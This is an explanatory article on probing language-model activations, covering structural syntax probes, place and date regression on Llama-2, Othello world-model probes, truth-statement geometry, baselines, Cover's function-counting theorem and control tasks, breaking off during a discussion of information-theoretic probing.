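# Does Successful Probing Show That Language Models Represent Human-Verified Knowledge?

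## What is a probe, and what are human-verified facts?

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict missing or following words. To make a prediction, it computes long lists of numbers whose meanings nobody assigns in advance. A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict one kind of fact from these numbers, such as whether a word is a verb, where a city lies, or which squares of a game board hold a black disc. Researchers can check the probe's answers because people have already established the correct ones, by surveying the city, fixing the rules of the game or labelling the sentence. Probes often predict such facts well, and some researchers have concluded from this that language models contain something like a map of the world. Whether the results support that conclusion depends on what a probe measures and where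 the correct answers come from.

### From text to activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words: "Caspian Sea" might become "Cas", "pian" and "Sea". For each token it looks up a starting list of numbers, the embedding, and passes that list through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying models' internals, write the work of one layer as two additions (leaving out some rescaling):

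h′ = h + attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the list of numbers entering the layer. Attention brings in information from other tokens, so the list at "Sea" can include information from "Cas" and "pian". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each token separately, and the survey links it with the retrieval of stored facts. Both steps add their outputs to the list, so after twenty layers the numbers at "Sea" are the original embedding plus the outputs of twenty rounds of attention and MLP.

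The list of numbers for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. A ten-token sentence in a 32-layer model produces 320 activations, so anyone who trains a probe has to choose which to use. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for the coordinates of places in Llama-2, a family of models whose activations contain 4,096 to 8,192 numbers. They fed each place name to the model and saved the last token's activation at every layer. Each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole name. The choice of token affects the result. When Gurnee and Tegmark probed newspaper headlines for their dates, they got better predictions from a full stop added after the headline than from its last word.

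### How a probe learns

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) studied image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces the idea in language research to 2015 studies of word vectors. Researchers in both fields run the model, save its activations, pair each one with a label and fit the probe to these pairs, leaving the model unchanged.

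For a yes-or-no fact the usual tool is a logistic probe:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid turns w·h + b into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, h = (1, 0.5), and the probe has w = (2, −1) and b = 0. The score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the sigmoid of 1.5 is 0.82, so the probe gives "yes" a probability of 82%.

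Training finds w and b. For each example, the program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe assigned to the correct label. If the correct label here is "yes", the loss is 0.20; if it is "no", the loss is 1.70. The program shifts the weights to reduce the loss. One step of size 1 on the "yes" label moves w to (2.18, −0.91) and b to 0.18, which raises the probability for the same activation from 0.82 to 0.87. The program repeats this over thousands of examples, which shift the weights in different directions, until the average loss stops falling. Alain and Bengio point out that this problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally optimal. With more than two labels, the probe has one set of weights per label, and the softmax function makes the probabilities add up to 1.

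A probe of this kind is linear, and it misses most of what an activation contains. In the toy case, h = (2, 2.5) also scores exactly 1.5, although both numbers have changed, because the change is at right angles to w. Researchers often prefer linear probes because they are so limited. A probe that can only weight and add its inputs does little computing of its own, so its success suggests that the model has already put the information into an accessible form. Alain and Bengio illustrate accessibility with a photograph of a lion. The image file, printed out as raw computer code, contains at least as much information as the picture, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only from the picture. Similarly, later layers of a network cannot add information about the input that was missing from earlier ones, but they can make the existing information easier to read.

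For numerical facts such as latitude, Gurnee and Tegmark used ridge regression. They stacked the activations as the rows of a table A and the true coordinates as the rows of a table Y, and solved for the weights W:

Ŵ = argmin ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

The left-hand term is the squared error of the predictions AW. The right-hand term penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two examples have the single numbers 1 and 2 as activations, and their targets are 2 and 4. With λ = 0, the best weight is 2 and the fit is perfect. With λ = 5, the weight shrinks to 10 / (5 + 5) = 1, so the penalty only makes the fit worse in this small case. With thousands of weights and noisy data, it keeps the probe from fitting chance patterns in its training examples.

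### What the scores measure

A probe with 4,096 weights can memorise a good deal. Alain and Bengio warn that very large models can fit labels assigned at random, and that a probe which did the same would measure nothing. Researchers therefore hold some examples back from training and score the probe on those alone. (Control tasks, which give the same inputs arbitrary labels, check for memorising more directly.)

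Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance. If two true statements score 1.5 and 0.2 and two false ones score 0.4 and −1, three of the four true–false pairs are ranked correctly, so the AUROC is 0.75. For numerical targets, the common measure is R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain. If three cities lie at latitudes 10, 20 and 30 and a probe predicts 12, 20 and 28, the squared errors sum to 8, the squared distances from the mean sum to 200, and R² is 1 − 8/200 = 0.96. Predicting the mean every time gives an R² of 0, and doing worse than that on new data gives a negative value.

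None of these numbers means much without a baseline. Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. If 90% of the statements in a dataset are true, a rule that always answers "true" gets 90% accuracy without using the activations, so 87.8 would be poor. That rule's AUROC is 0.5, which is one reason to report both measures. For the board game Othello, where a square is black, white or empty, *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) puts chance at 0.46, well above the one in three that equally common labels would give. A probe can also beat the base rate when the network has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio placed probes on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and its random layers alone cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

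### Asking the model instead

The word "probe" also refers to a different method, in which researchers put questions to a model and mark its answers. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such test, LAMA. The researchers turned facts stored as triples, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and had models rank about 21,000 candidate words for the gap. They trained no classifier on hidden states, and counted a model as knowing a fact if it filled the gap correctly.

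BERT-large, the strongest model Petroni and colleagues tested, ranked the right word first for 32.3% of about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database. Always guessing the most common answers for each type of question scored 22.0%. The phrasing of the question also changed the results, so they call their scores a lower bound on what the models know. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) adds that gap-filling tests can underestimate models that only predict forwards, as most newer ones do.

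Richardson and Sabharwal (2019), in *What Does My QA Model Know?*, used a program to write multiple-choice questions from a dictionary and from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. Their models answered many single questions well. On the WordNet questions, accuracy fell by 14 to 44% when the test required a model to know several facts about the same concept.

Question tests and classifiers can give opposite results for the same fact. A question test misses information that a model carries if the model answers with a different word from the expected one. A classifier may find information that never affects the model's answers. The classifier is also trained on labelled facts, so some of its accuracy may come from those labels.

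### Where the right answers come from

Coordinates come from gazetteers, which *Digital gazetteers* (Wijegunarathna, Stock and Jones, 2025) describes as stores of place names, place types and locations. It finds that gazetteers share no common standard and contain little to show whether records in two of them refer to the same place. Volunteers supply much of the newer data, and their coverage is uneven. *A Survey of Volunteered Open Geo-Knowledge Bases in the Semantic Web* (2014) describes thinner coverage of rural and low-income areas in OpenStreetMap, a map that anyone can edit. Gurnee and Tegmark took their world places from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and dropped any place with fewer than 5,000 page views in three years, so their world score concerns places that people look up. Even correct coordinates for a sea or a county depend on a convention, because neither has a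 single latitude.

Labels based on game rules are the most reliable. In Othello the list of moves determines the whole board, as Garg notes, so a label can be wrong only if the program that replays the game has a bug. Researchers still have to choose how to describe each disc, since the same disc can be labeled "black" or "mine", meaning that it belongs to the player whose turn it is.

Grammar is less settled. Researchers take its labels from treebanks, collections of sentences in which annotators have marked each word's class and the grammatical links between words. According to *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011), a program called Fidditch made the first analysis of the Penn Treebank, a standard English collection. Annotators then corrected small errors but had no time for thorough revision, and the program's grammatical assumptions stayed in the labels. *Coordination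 Annotation Extension in the Penn Tree Bank* (2016) lists mistakes and inconsistencies in how the same collection treats coordinating conjunctions such as "and". *UD-English-CHILDES* (2025) reports that the auxiliaries "be" and "have" were often labelled as main verbs in recordings of conversations with children. For the *Thai Universal Dependency Treebank* (2024), an expert labelled 20 of the sentence trees afresh. Agreement with the original annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1), was 0.92 for word classes and 0.84 for types of grammatical link. That is strong agreement, but where competent annotators differ, a label counts as correct only because it matches one annotator's choice.

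Databases of general facts are often incomplete. In Petroni and colleagues' answer key, the answer to "A pond is for ___" is "fish", while BERT-large's first choice was "swimming". The key lists the politician Gordon Scholes's party as "Labor", while the model's first choice was "Labour". Generating questions automatically adds more noise, so Richardson and Sabharwal call their labels "silver-standard".

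Random errors in the labels mostly lower the score. If 5% of yes-or-no labels are wrong, a probe that reads the facts perfectly will score about 95%. Systematic errors are worse because a probe can learn them and have its wrong answers marked correct. The labeled facts may also overlap with the model's training data. BERT was trained on Wikipedia, which is also the source of many of LAMA's facts, so Petroni and colleagues caution that BERT may have learned which names occur together without understanding the sentences.

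### Four claims, in rising order of strength

A successful probe can prompt very different conclusions. The table sets them out for one fact, the latitude of a city.

| Claim | What it would mean | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is decodable | A probe predicts the latitude of cities outside its training examples | The held-out score, set against a base rate |
| The model represents it | The activations carry latitude itself, and the probe does not assemble it from something else | Criteria on which researchers differ |
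| The model uses it | Changing the latitude in the activations changes the answer to "Which city is further north?" | An intervention on the activations |
| The model reasons with it | The model reaches that answer by comparing two latitudes | Evidence about the steps in between |

A probe's score directly measures only whether a fact can be decoded from the model's activations. Gurnee and Tegmark describe how a probe could succeed without the model representing latitude. Suppose the activations only mark which country a place is in. The probe could then learn one latitude per country from its training labels and put every place at the centre of its country. It would score well, but the information about each country's latitude would be stored in the probe.

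A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds, because researchers train the probe separately, after training the model. Belinkov observes that this procedure does not take into account the task the model was performing. Barez and colleagues note that an activation may contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and they list "the model uses P" among the conclusions that probing alone cannot support. They also warn that a low score does not show that a fact is absent from the activation, because the probe may be too simple to extract it.

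## Which human-verified facts have been read out of language models?

Researchers have decoded four main kinds of fact from language models: the grammatical structure of sentences, the locations of places and dates of events, the position in a board game, and the truth of short statements. The best-known results date from 2019 to 2023.

### Grammar

*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method described here, explains parse trees with the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The chef is the one without food, even though the words "the store was out of food" appear together. A parse tree links each word to the word it depends on. "Chef" and "was" are directly linked, so their distance in the tree is 1, while "store" and "was" are four links apart. The tree can be redrawn from the distances between all pairs of words, because any two words at distance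 1 must be directly linked.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether a simple transformation of a model's activations reproduces these distances. Their structural probe is a table of weights, B, that turns each word's activation h into a new list of numbers, Bh. The predicted tree distance between words i and j is the squared distance between their new lists:

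d_B(h_i, h_j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ(B(h_i − h_j)) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

Training chooses B so that these predictions come as close as possible to the true number of links, d_T, over all pairs of words in all training sentences:

min over B of Σ_s (1/|s|²) Σ_{i,j} |d_T(w_i, w_j) − d_B(h_i, h_j)²|

Here |s| is the number of words in sentence s. A sentence has |s|² pairs, so the division stops long sentences from dominating.

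Suppose each word's activation has three numbers: (0, 0, 5) for "chef", (1, 0, −2) for "was" and (0, 1.73, 1) for "store". On the raw activations, the squared distance from "chef" is 50 to "was" and 19 to "store", so "store" is nearer, even though "was" is nearer in the tree. If B keeps the first two numbers and drops the third, the squared distances become 1 from "chef" to "was", 3 from "chef" to "store" and 4 from "was" to "store", which match the tree distances. Squared distances suit a tree because the squared lengths of two legs at right angles add up to the squared distance between their ends (Pythagoras's theorem), just as links add up along a path.

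To draw a tree from the predictions, a program joins the closest pairs of words first, skipping any link that would close a loop, until every word has a connection. The score is the share of true links it recovers, ignoring their direction. The probes learned from the training part of the Penn Treebank and Hewitt and Manning scored them on its test part. They examined ELMo and BERT, two English models from 2018. Hewitt (2024), in *Understanding Language Models Through Discovery and by Design*, his doctoral dissertation, gives the results:

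| Source of the tree | True links recovered |
|---|---|
| Linking each word to the next, with no probe | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word embeddings, without context | 26.8% |
| An untrained network on top of those embeddings | 59.8% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The most informative comparison is with the untrained network, which mixes information between words and has the same capacity as the ELMo layer but has learned nothing about English. Training therefore accounts for the 17-point difference between the untrained network's 59.8% and the ELMo layer's 77.0%. A second probe used the squared length of Bh to predict each word's depth in the tree. It identified the root of the sentence 90.1% of the time on BERT-large, compared with 64.4% on the untrained network.

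The information also occupies few dimensions. Each of BERT-large's activations contains 1,024 numbers, but Hewitt found no further gain once B produced more than 64 or 128 numbers. He concedes that a deep network probe would almost certainly recover more links, but the structural probe tests the narrower claim that one fixed measure of distance fits the trees of all sentences. That claim is only approximately true, since BERT-large's probe still misses more than one link in six. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* shows trees with mistakes that no ordinary parser would make, such as attaching "the" to a verb.

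Researchers still use the design on newer models. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) uses a different treebank, the English Web Treebank, and trains a 64-row B for every layer. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) breaks the score down by type of grammatical link, and its training data contain 42 types. A single average can hide the fact that a probe finds some types easily and misses others.

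### Places and dates

The first broad test on geography gave a weak result. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, took the coordinates of 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants from a commercial database and added the central points of 249 countries and territories. They put each name into three short sentences, such as "She moved to X", and averaged the activations of the last four layers. They trained probes on a random 80% of the places and tested them on the rest.

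The probes missed by 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres on average, which is often good enough to find the right continent. To see how much of this was chance, Liétard and colleagues shuffled the coordinates among the places, trained the probes again and computed the error reduction:

error reduction = 1 − (error on the true coordinates / error on the shuffled coordinates)

If the probe misses by 3,000 kilometres with the true coordinates and by 6,000 with shuffled ones, the error reduction is 0.5. For cities, linear probes reached 0.56 on BERT-large and 0.36 on GPT-2. On Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one list of numbers regardless of context, a linear probe reached 0.50 and a small neural network reached 0.67, the best result for cities. Much of the geography in these models could therefore be learned from which words tend to appear together. On an easier question, whether two countries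 share a border, probes were 81 to 87% accurate, compared with about 51% with shuffled labels.

Two years later Gurnee and Tegmark obtained far better predictions from Llama-2. They built three datasets of places and three of dates. The places in the United States came from DBpedia and a census data aggregator, and those in New York came from the city's open data. The dates were the death years of historical figures from 1000 BC to AD 2000, the release dates of songs, films and books since 1950, and the publication dates of *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. The table gives the held-out R² of linear probes 60% of the way through the smallest and largest Llama-2 models, which have 7 and 70 billion parameters.

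| Dataset | Number of names | R², 7B | R², 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Small neural networks used as probes did little better than linear ones. On the 70B model, they raised the world score from 0.91 to 0.93 and lowered the New York score from 0.36 to 0.31. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that a linear probe can recover whatever the activations contain about place and time. The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking the model for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens in front of the name lowered the scores noticeably.

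The two studies differed in several ways, including their models, places and layers, so model size alone may not explain the improvement. Gurnee and Tegmark did find that larger models within a family gave better scores. They also tested Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and found that Llama-2 gave much better scores. They suspect the reason is the amount of training text, since Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama-2 on 2 trillion. The poor New York scores fit this explanation, because few texts mention a particular school or housing block.

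Testing on a random split of places cannot rule out that the activations encode only which country each place is in. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left one whole country out of the training data and tested the probes on that country. They measured proximity error, which for each place is the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to that place's true location than its own predicted position is. A perfect probe scores 0 and random guessing scores 0.5.

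On the 70B model, the average error for places in a country was 0.071 with the usual split and 0.164 when the probe's training data left out that country. Leaving out a US state raised the error from 0.121 to 0.188, and leaving out a New York borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to guessing. Leaving out a century of historical figures barely changed the error (0.115 and 0.119).

If the activations held only a separate marker for each country, a probe could not place a country left out of its training data. The error of 0.164 therefore counts against the simplest version of that explanation. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction relative to other places but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned a spatial layout and that the probe memorises how to convert it into latitude and longitude.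 They acknowledge that a hierarchy of markers could produce a similar result. For example, if the model had a marker for West Africa, a probe trained on Ghana and Senegal could place Togo roughly right even if the model had no finer map.

They also trained probes with a whole type of entity left out, such as natural landmarks, and then tested them on that type. The average error for world places rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, so probes trained on some types of place worked fairly well on others. Songs, films and books were the main exception, where the error rose from 0.159 to 0.271.

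### Board games

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of opposing discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can change the colour of discs far from the one just placed, so a list of moves does not directly give the colours on the board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start, and they didn't give it the rules or show it a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, they trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves.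 That copy's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to label each square black, white or empty, using 80% of the activations for training and the rest for testing. Linear probes mislabelled at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer cut the error to 1.7% on the trained network but only to about 25% on the untrained one. They concluded that the network represents the board in a form that no linear probe can read.

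Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels and reached a different conclusion. They marked each disc as "mine" or "theirs" from the side of the player about to move. On 1,000 held-out games the accuracies at the best layers were:

| Probe and labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 75.0% |
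| One hidden layer, black/white/empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/theirs/empty | 99.6% |

Both sets of labels describe the same board, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one into the other. A linear probe cannot make that translation. Suppose the activation contains a number s for square F5, which is +1 if the disc there is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and a number t, which is +1 if black moves next and −1 if white does. A disc that stays black changes from mine to theirs as the turn passes, so s changes sign although the colour does not:

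| Disc on F5 | Next to move | s | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 | +1 |
| White | White | +1 | −1 |

A linear probe for "black" computes a·s + c·t + b, which should be positive in the first two rows and negative in the last two. The first two rows require a + c + b > 0 and −a − c + b > 0, and adding these gives b > 0. The last two require −a + c + b < 0 and a − c + b < 0, which together give b < 0. No weights satisfy both conditions. A probe for "mine" only has to check whether s is positive.

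A probe with one hidden layer can separate the black rows from the white rows. The sum relu(s + t − 1) + relu(−s − t − 1), where relu(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, equals 1 in both black rows and 0 in both white rows. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, the blog post that preceded the paper, Nanda guessed that Li and colleagues' successful probes had learned a combination of this kind. He also found that a linear probe trained only on positions with the same player to move was almost perfectly accurate. When he reversed its output, it worked reasonably well on the other player's turns, as expected from the table.

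The argument also explains why the linear colour probe scored about 75% even though it could not tell the colours apart. Whether a square is empty depends only on whether someone has played there, which a linear probe can read. Li and colleagues report that about 53% of squares in their data are empty. A probe that identified all of these and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 76% of the time.

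A network has reason to use the mine/theirs form because one rule can then serve both sides. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the legality of a move depends only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. It also reports that linear probes with these labels succeed even on a single-layer Othello model. Nanda and colleagues take the comparison as a warning that labels that look natural to a person may not match the form in which the network keeps the information, and that a low linear score may only mean the researchers chose the wrong description.

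Their probe's accuracy falls towards the end of games. The baseline is also odd, since their linear probe on an untrained network was right on only 34 to 37% of squares, less than a constant guess of "empty" would achieve. Li and colleagues' untrained baseline of 71 to 73% is more demanding, although it applies to the colour labels. The score of 99.6% is well above both baselines. Both teams also edited the activations and found that the predicted moves changed to fit the edited board.

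*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven kinds of model, including Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, each predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models produced two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Previous training on ordinary language often made the models worse at Othello.

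Yuan and Søgaard compared models by looking for a linear map W that turns one model's activations F₁ into another's F₂, minimising ‖WF₁ − F₂‖, instead of repeating the square-by-square probes. They then measured how similar the activations were after the mapping. They report high similarity and accuracies of up to 99% at matching positions without paired examples, and consider this stronger evidence than the earlier probes. It is strong evidence that different architectures learn similar structure from the same games. But two models could also be similar because both track which squares players have used, so each square's colour still has to be tested separately.

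In 2021, Toshniwal and colleagues trained models on chess games and inferred from the predicted moves that the models were tracking the board. Li and colleagues built on that study. Karvonen (2024) then trained linear probes on a chess model's activations and recovered the positions of the pieces.

### True and false statements

Truth is a property of a statement itself, unlike coordinates and game boards, which belong to the things a text describes, and a probe for truth would have to work across subjects. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built datasets of short, clearly true or false statements for this purpose. One uses the form "The city of ___ is in ___", which is true for Lima and Peru and false for Lima and Japan. Others cover the English meanings of Spanish words or which of two numbers is larger. Further sets add "not" to the statements or join two of them with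 "and" or "or".

Marks and Tegmark ran the statements through Llama models and plotted the activations along the directions in which they varied most. On the simple datasets, true and false statements formed separate groups, even though the plotting method had no access to the labels. Linear probes trained on one subject also worked on some others. A probe that had only learned which cities go with which countries could not do this. Later researchers have tested how far probes generalize across subjects.

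### How firm the labels are, and which models they describe

The four domains differ in how much a competent person could dispute the correct answer.

| Domain | What settles the label | Where doubt remains | Models in the main studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | The rules of the game | Only in programming errors | Othello-GPT; seven others in Yuan and Søgaard |
| Places | Databases of coordinates | The single point chosen for a country, county or sea | BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2; Llama-2 and Pythia |
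| Dates | Published records | Death years in antiquity | Llama-2 and Pythia |
| Simple statements | Facts that anyone can look up | Few cases, because the statements are so simple | Llama models |
| Grammar | Annotators who follow a written scheme | The scheme itself and hard sentences | ELMo and BERT |

Linguists disagree about which of two linked words governs the other, for instance a preposition or its noun. Hewitt and Manning's design partly avoids this problem by using distances between words in the parse tree. Hewitt notes that these distances depend less on such decisions than a direct test of which word governs which does. The score still measures agreement with one scheme, Stanford Dependencies, so a model that organised sentences in another defensible way would score lower.

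These scores can't be used to rank the domains, because recovering 82.5% of grammatical links, explaining 91% of the variance in coordinates and labelling 99.6% of squares correctly are different tasks with different baselines. Garg re-analysed probes for geography, Othello and truth to check how much of their success the input text alone could explain, and found that some of the original claims hold while the text largely explains others.

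The labels for Othello are the most certain, but Othello-GPT is the least like an ordinary language model, because it was trained only on games that follow one short set of rules. Nanda calls any extension of the result to language models speculative. He notes that Othello has an exact solution for a network to find, and that Othello-GPT probably has more capacity than its task requires, while a language model could always use more. Gurnee and Tegmark's results are more direct evidence about language models because they come from models trained on ordinary text.

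## Could the probe have learned the answer by itself?

A flexible enough probe can fit labels that have no systematic relationship to the activations. For linear probes, a theorem Thomas Cover proved in 1965 gives the number of examples at which this stops being possible.

### How many labels a linear probe can fit

A linear yes-or-no probe draws a flat boundary through activation space and answers "yes" on one side of it. There are 2^p ways to label p activations "yes" or "no", and Cover counted how many of them a flat boundary can separate. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. Take a labelling that some boundary already separates. If a separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, so one old labelling gives two new ones. Otherwise the new point can only lie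 on one side, and the old labelling gives one. Forcing the boundary through a particular point uses up one dimension, so

C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

and repeating this step gives

C(p, N) = 2 × Σ_{i=0}^{N−1} (p − 1 choose i)

p is the number of points and N is the number of weights. The constant b counts as one more weight, because adding it has the same effect as appending a 1 to every activation, so a probe on 4,096-number activations has N = 4,097. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives the corresponding formula for boundaries with a constant, which has one extra term in the sum.

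Suppose an activation has only two numbers, so N = 3. For three points the formula gives 2 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 8, which is every possible labelling. For four points it gives 14 out of 16. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings are those that give one label to one pair of opposite corners and the other label to the other pair. A linear probe could not distinguish black from white in Othello because the four combinations of s and t form a square, with the two black cases at opposite corners. For six points the formula gives 32 out of 64, or half.

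*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) gives the general rule that a linear boundary with N adjustable parameters can separate every labelling of p points when p is at most N, and exactly half of them when p = 2N. A linear probe on 4,096-number activations has 4,097 parameters, including its bias, so it can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 points and half of all labellings of 8,194. The share it can fit drops abruptly around that point, from about 98.5% at 8,000 points to about 1.2% at 8,400.

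A dataset of 2,000 true and false statements is far below the limit. A linear probe could fit it perfectly even if the labels were random, so perfect training accuracy is not evidence that the probe has learned anything about truth. The fit also doesn't determine the answer for a new statement. Any labelling of 2,001 points is separable too, so among the boundaries that fit the first 2,000 labels, some classify the new statement as true and others as false. If the labels of held-out statements were random, any probe would average 50% on them. Scoring well above that on held-out statements requires some regularity that the training and test examples share.

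The theorem assumes that the points are in general position, which in the two-number case means that no three lie on a line. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, point out that this assumption usually fails when data concentrate on a structure with few dimensions. They divide such data into pieces and show that the halfway point falls to twice the smallest number of dimensions that any piece spans. If 2,000 activations all lay in the same 500 dimensions, a probe could fit almost no random labelling of them, so a perfect fit would be informative. A held-out test is simpler because it doesn't require knowing how many dimensions the activations fill.

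### Control tasks

A probe can do well on a held-out test by memorising if the same items appear in training and testing. For example, most words in the test sentences will also have appeared in the training sentences, so a probe for word classes could do well by learning one label per word. This could happen even if the activations identified each word but contained no other information about grammar.

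Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can learn a task by themselves. Their real task was to assign one of 45 word classes to each word in the Penn Treebank. For the control task, they drew a random class for each distinct word, with common classes more likely, and gave that class to every occurrence of the word in training and testing. For example, if they drew "preposition" for "dog", then "dog" was labeled a preposition in every sentence. They then trained the same kind of probe on the same activations with these labels. Nothing about English predicts the labels, so the probe can succeed only by identifying the word and remembering its class. It can only guess for words that never occurred in training.

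They subtract one score from the other:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The activations came from the first layer of ELMo. The multilayer probes had hidden layers of 1,000 units unless the table says otherwise.

| Probe | Word classes | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
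| Two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the multilayer ones learn arbitrary labels nearly as well as real labels, so their accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo organises words by class. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowered accuracy on the real task but took 12 points off the control score. Dropout, the usual way of restraining a probe, switches off random parts of it during training. It did not help here, as the selectivity of the one-hidden-layer probe fell slightly, from 4.5 to 4.1.

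Hewitt and Liang also tested probes that find the word each word depends on in the parse tree. For the control, they trained the probe to follow an arbitrary rule for each word, which always linked it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer found 92.3% of the real links and 93.0% of the arbitrary ones, a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler probe, which compares two activations through a single table of weights, found 89.0% and 82.4%. Selectivity alone cannot show whether the multilayer probe's extra accuracy on the real links comes from patterns in the activations that the simpler probe cannot detect or from its greater capacity to memorise.

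The linear probe's 71.2% on arbitrary labels shows what it could memorise, but it may not have memorised anything when it learned the real ones. Selectivity therefore doesn't show how much of a score comes from the model and how much from the probe. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, used the control to check what a probe on RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, could learn by itself. Their probe scored 96% on word classes and 63% on the control, and they took the 33-point gap as a sign that it was not too expressive.

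The method suits labels that belong to words, but Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply it to properties of whole sentences. If each statement appears only once and receives its own random label, every probe scores 50% on held-out statements, however much it can memorise. Similarly, the shuffled city coordinates that Liétard and colleagues used give a chance level but do not test memorisation. A closer equivalent for places would assign each country an arbitrary location and test the probe on new cities. A good score would show that the probe can recognise a city's country and return the location it memorised for that country.

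### The information was already in the input

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the attempt to separate what the probe learned from what the activations contain. They define the aim of probing as measuring mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

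H(T) is the uncertainty in bits about the label before seeing the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe can only overestimate the remaining uncertainty, so every probe gives a lower limit on the information the activation carries about the label, and the most accurate probe gives the best estimate. This definition gives no reason to prefer a simple probe. Pimentel and colleagues also ask why a good probe should be bad at memorising, since people learn much of a language, including its words, by heart.

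Their definition has an awkward consequence. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, states that computing something from an input cannot add information about a label:

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; f(S))

Here S is the sentence and f(S) is anything computed from it, including a model's activations. Pimentel and colleagues add the mild assumption that BERT never produces the same activation for two different inputs. In principle, one could then recover the sentence from the activations, so the two sides are equal and BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

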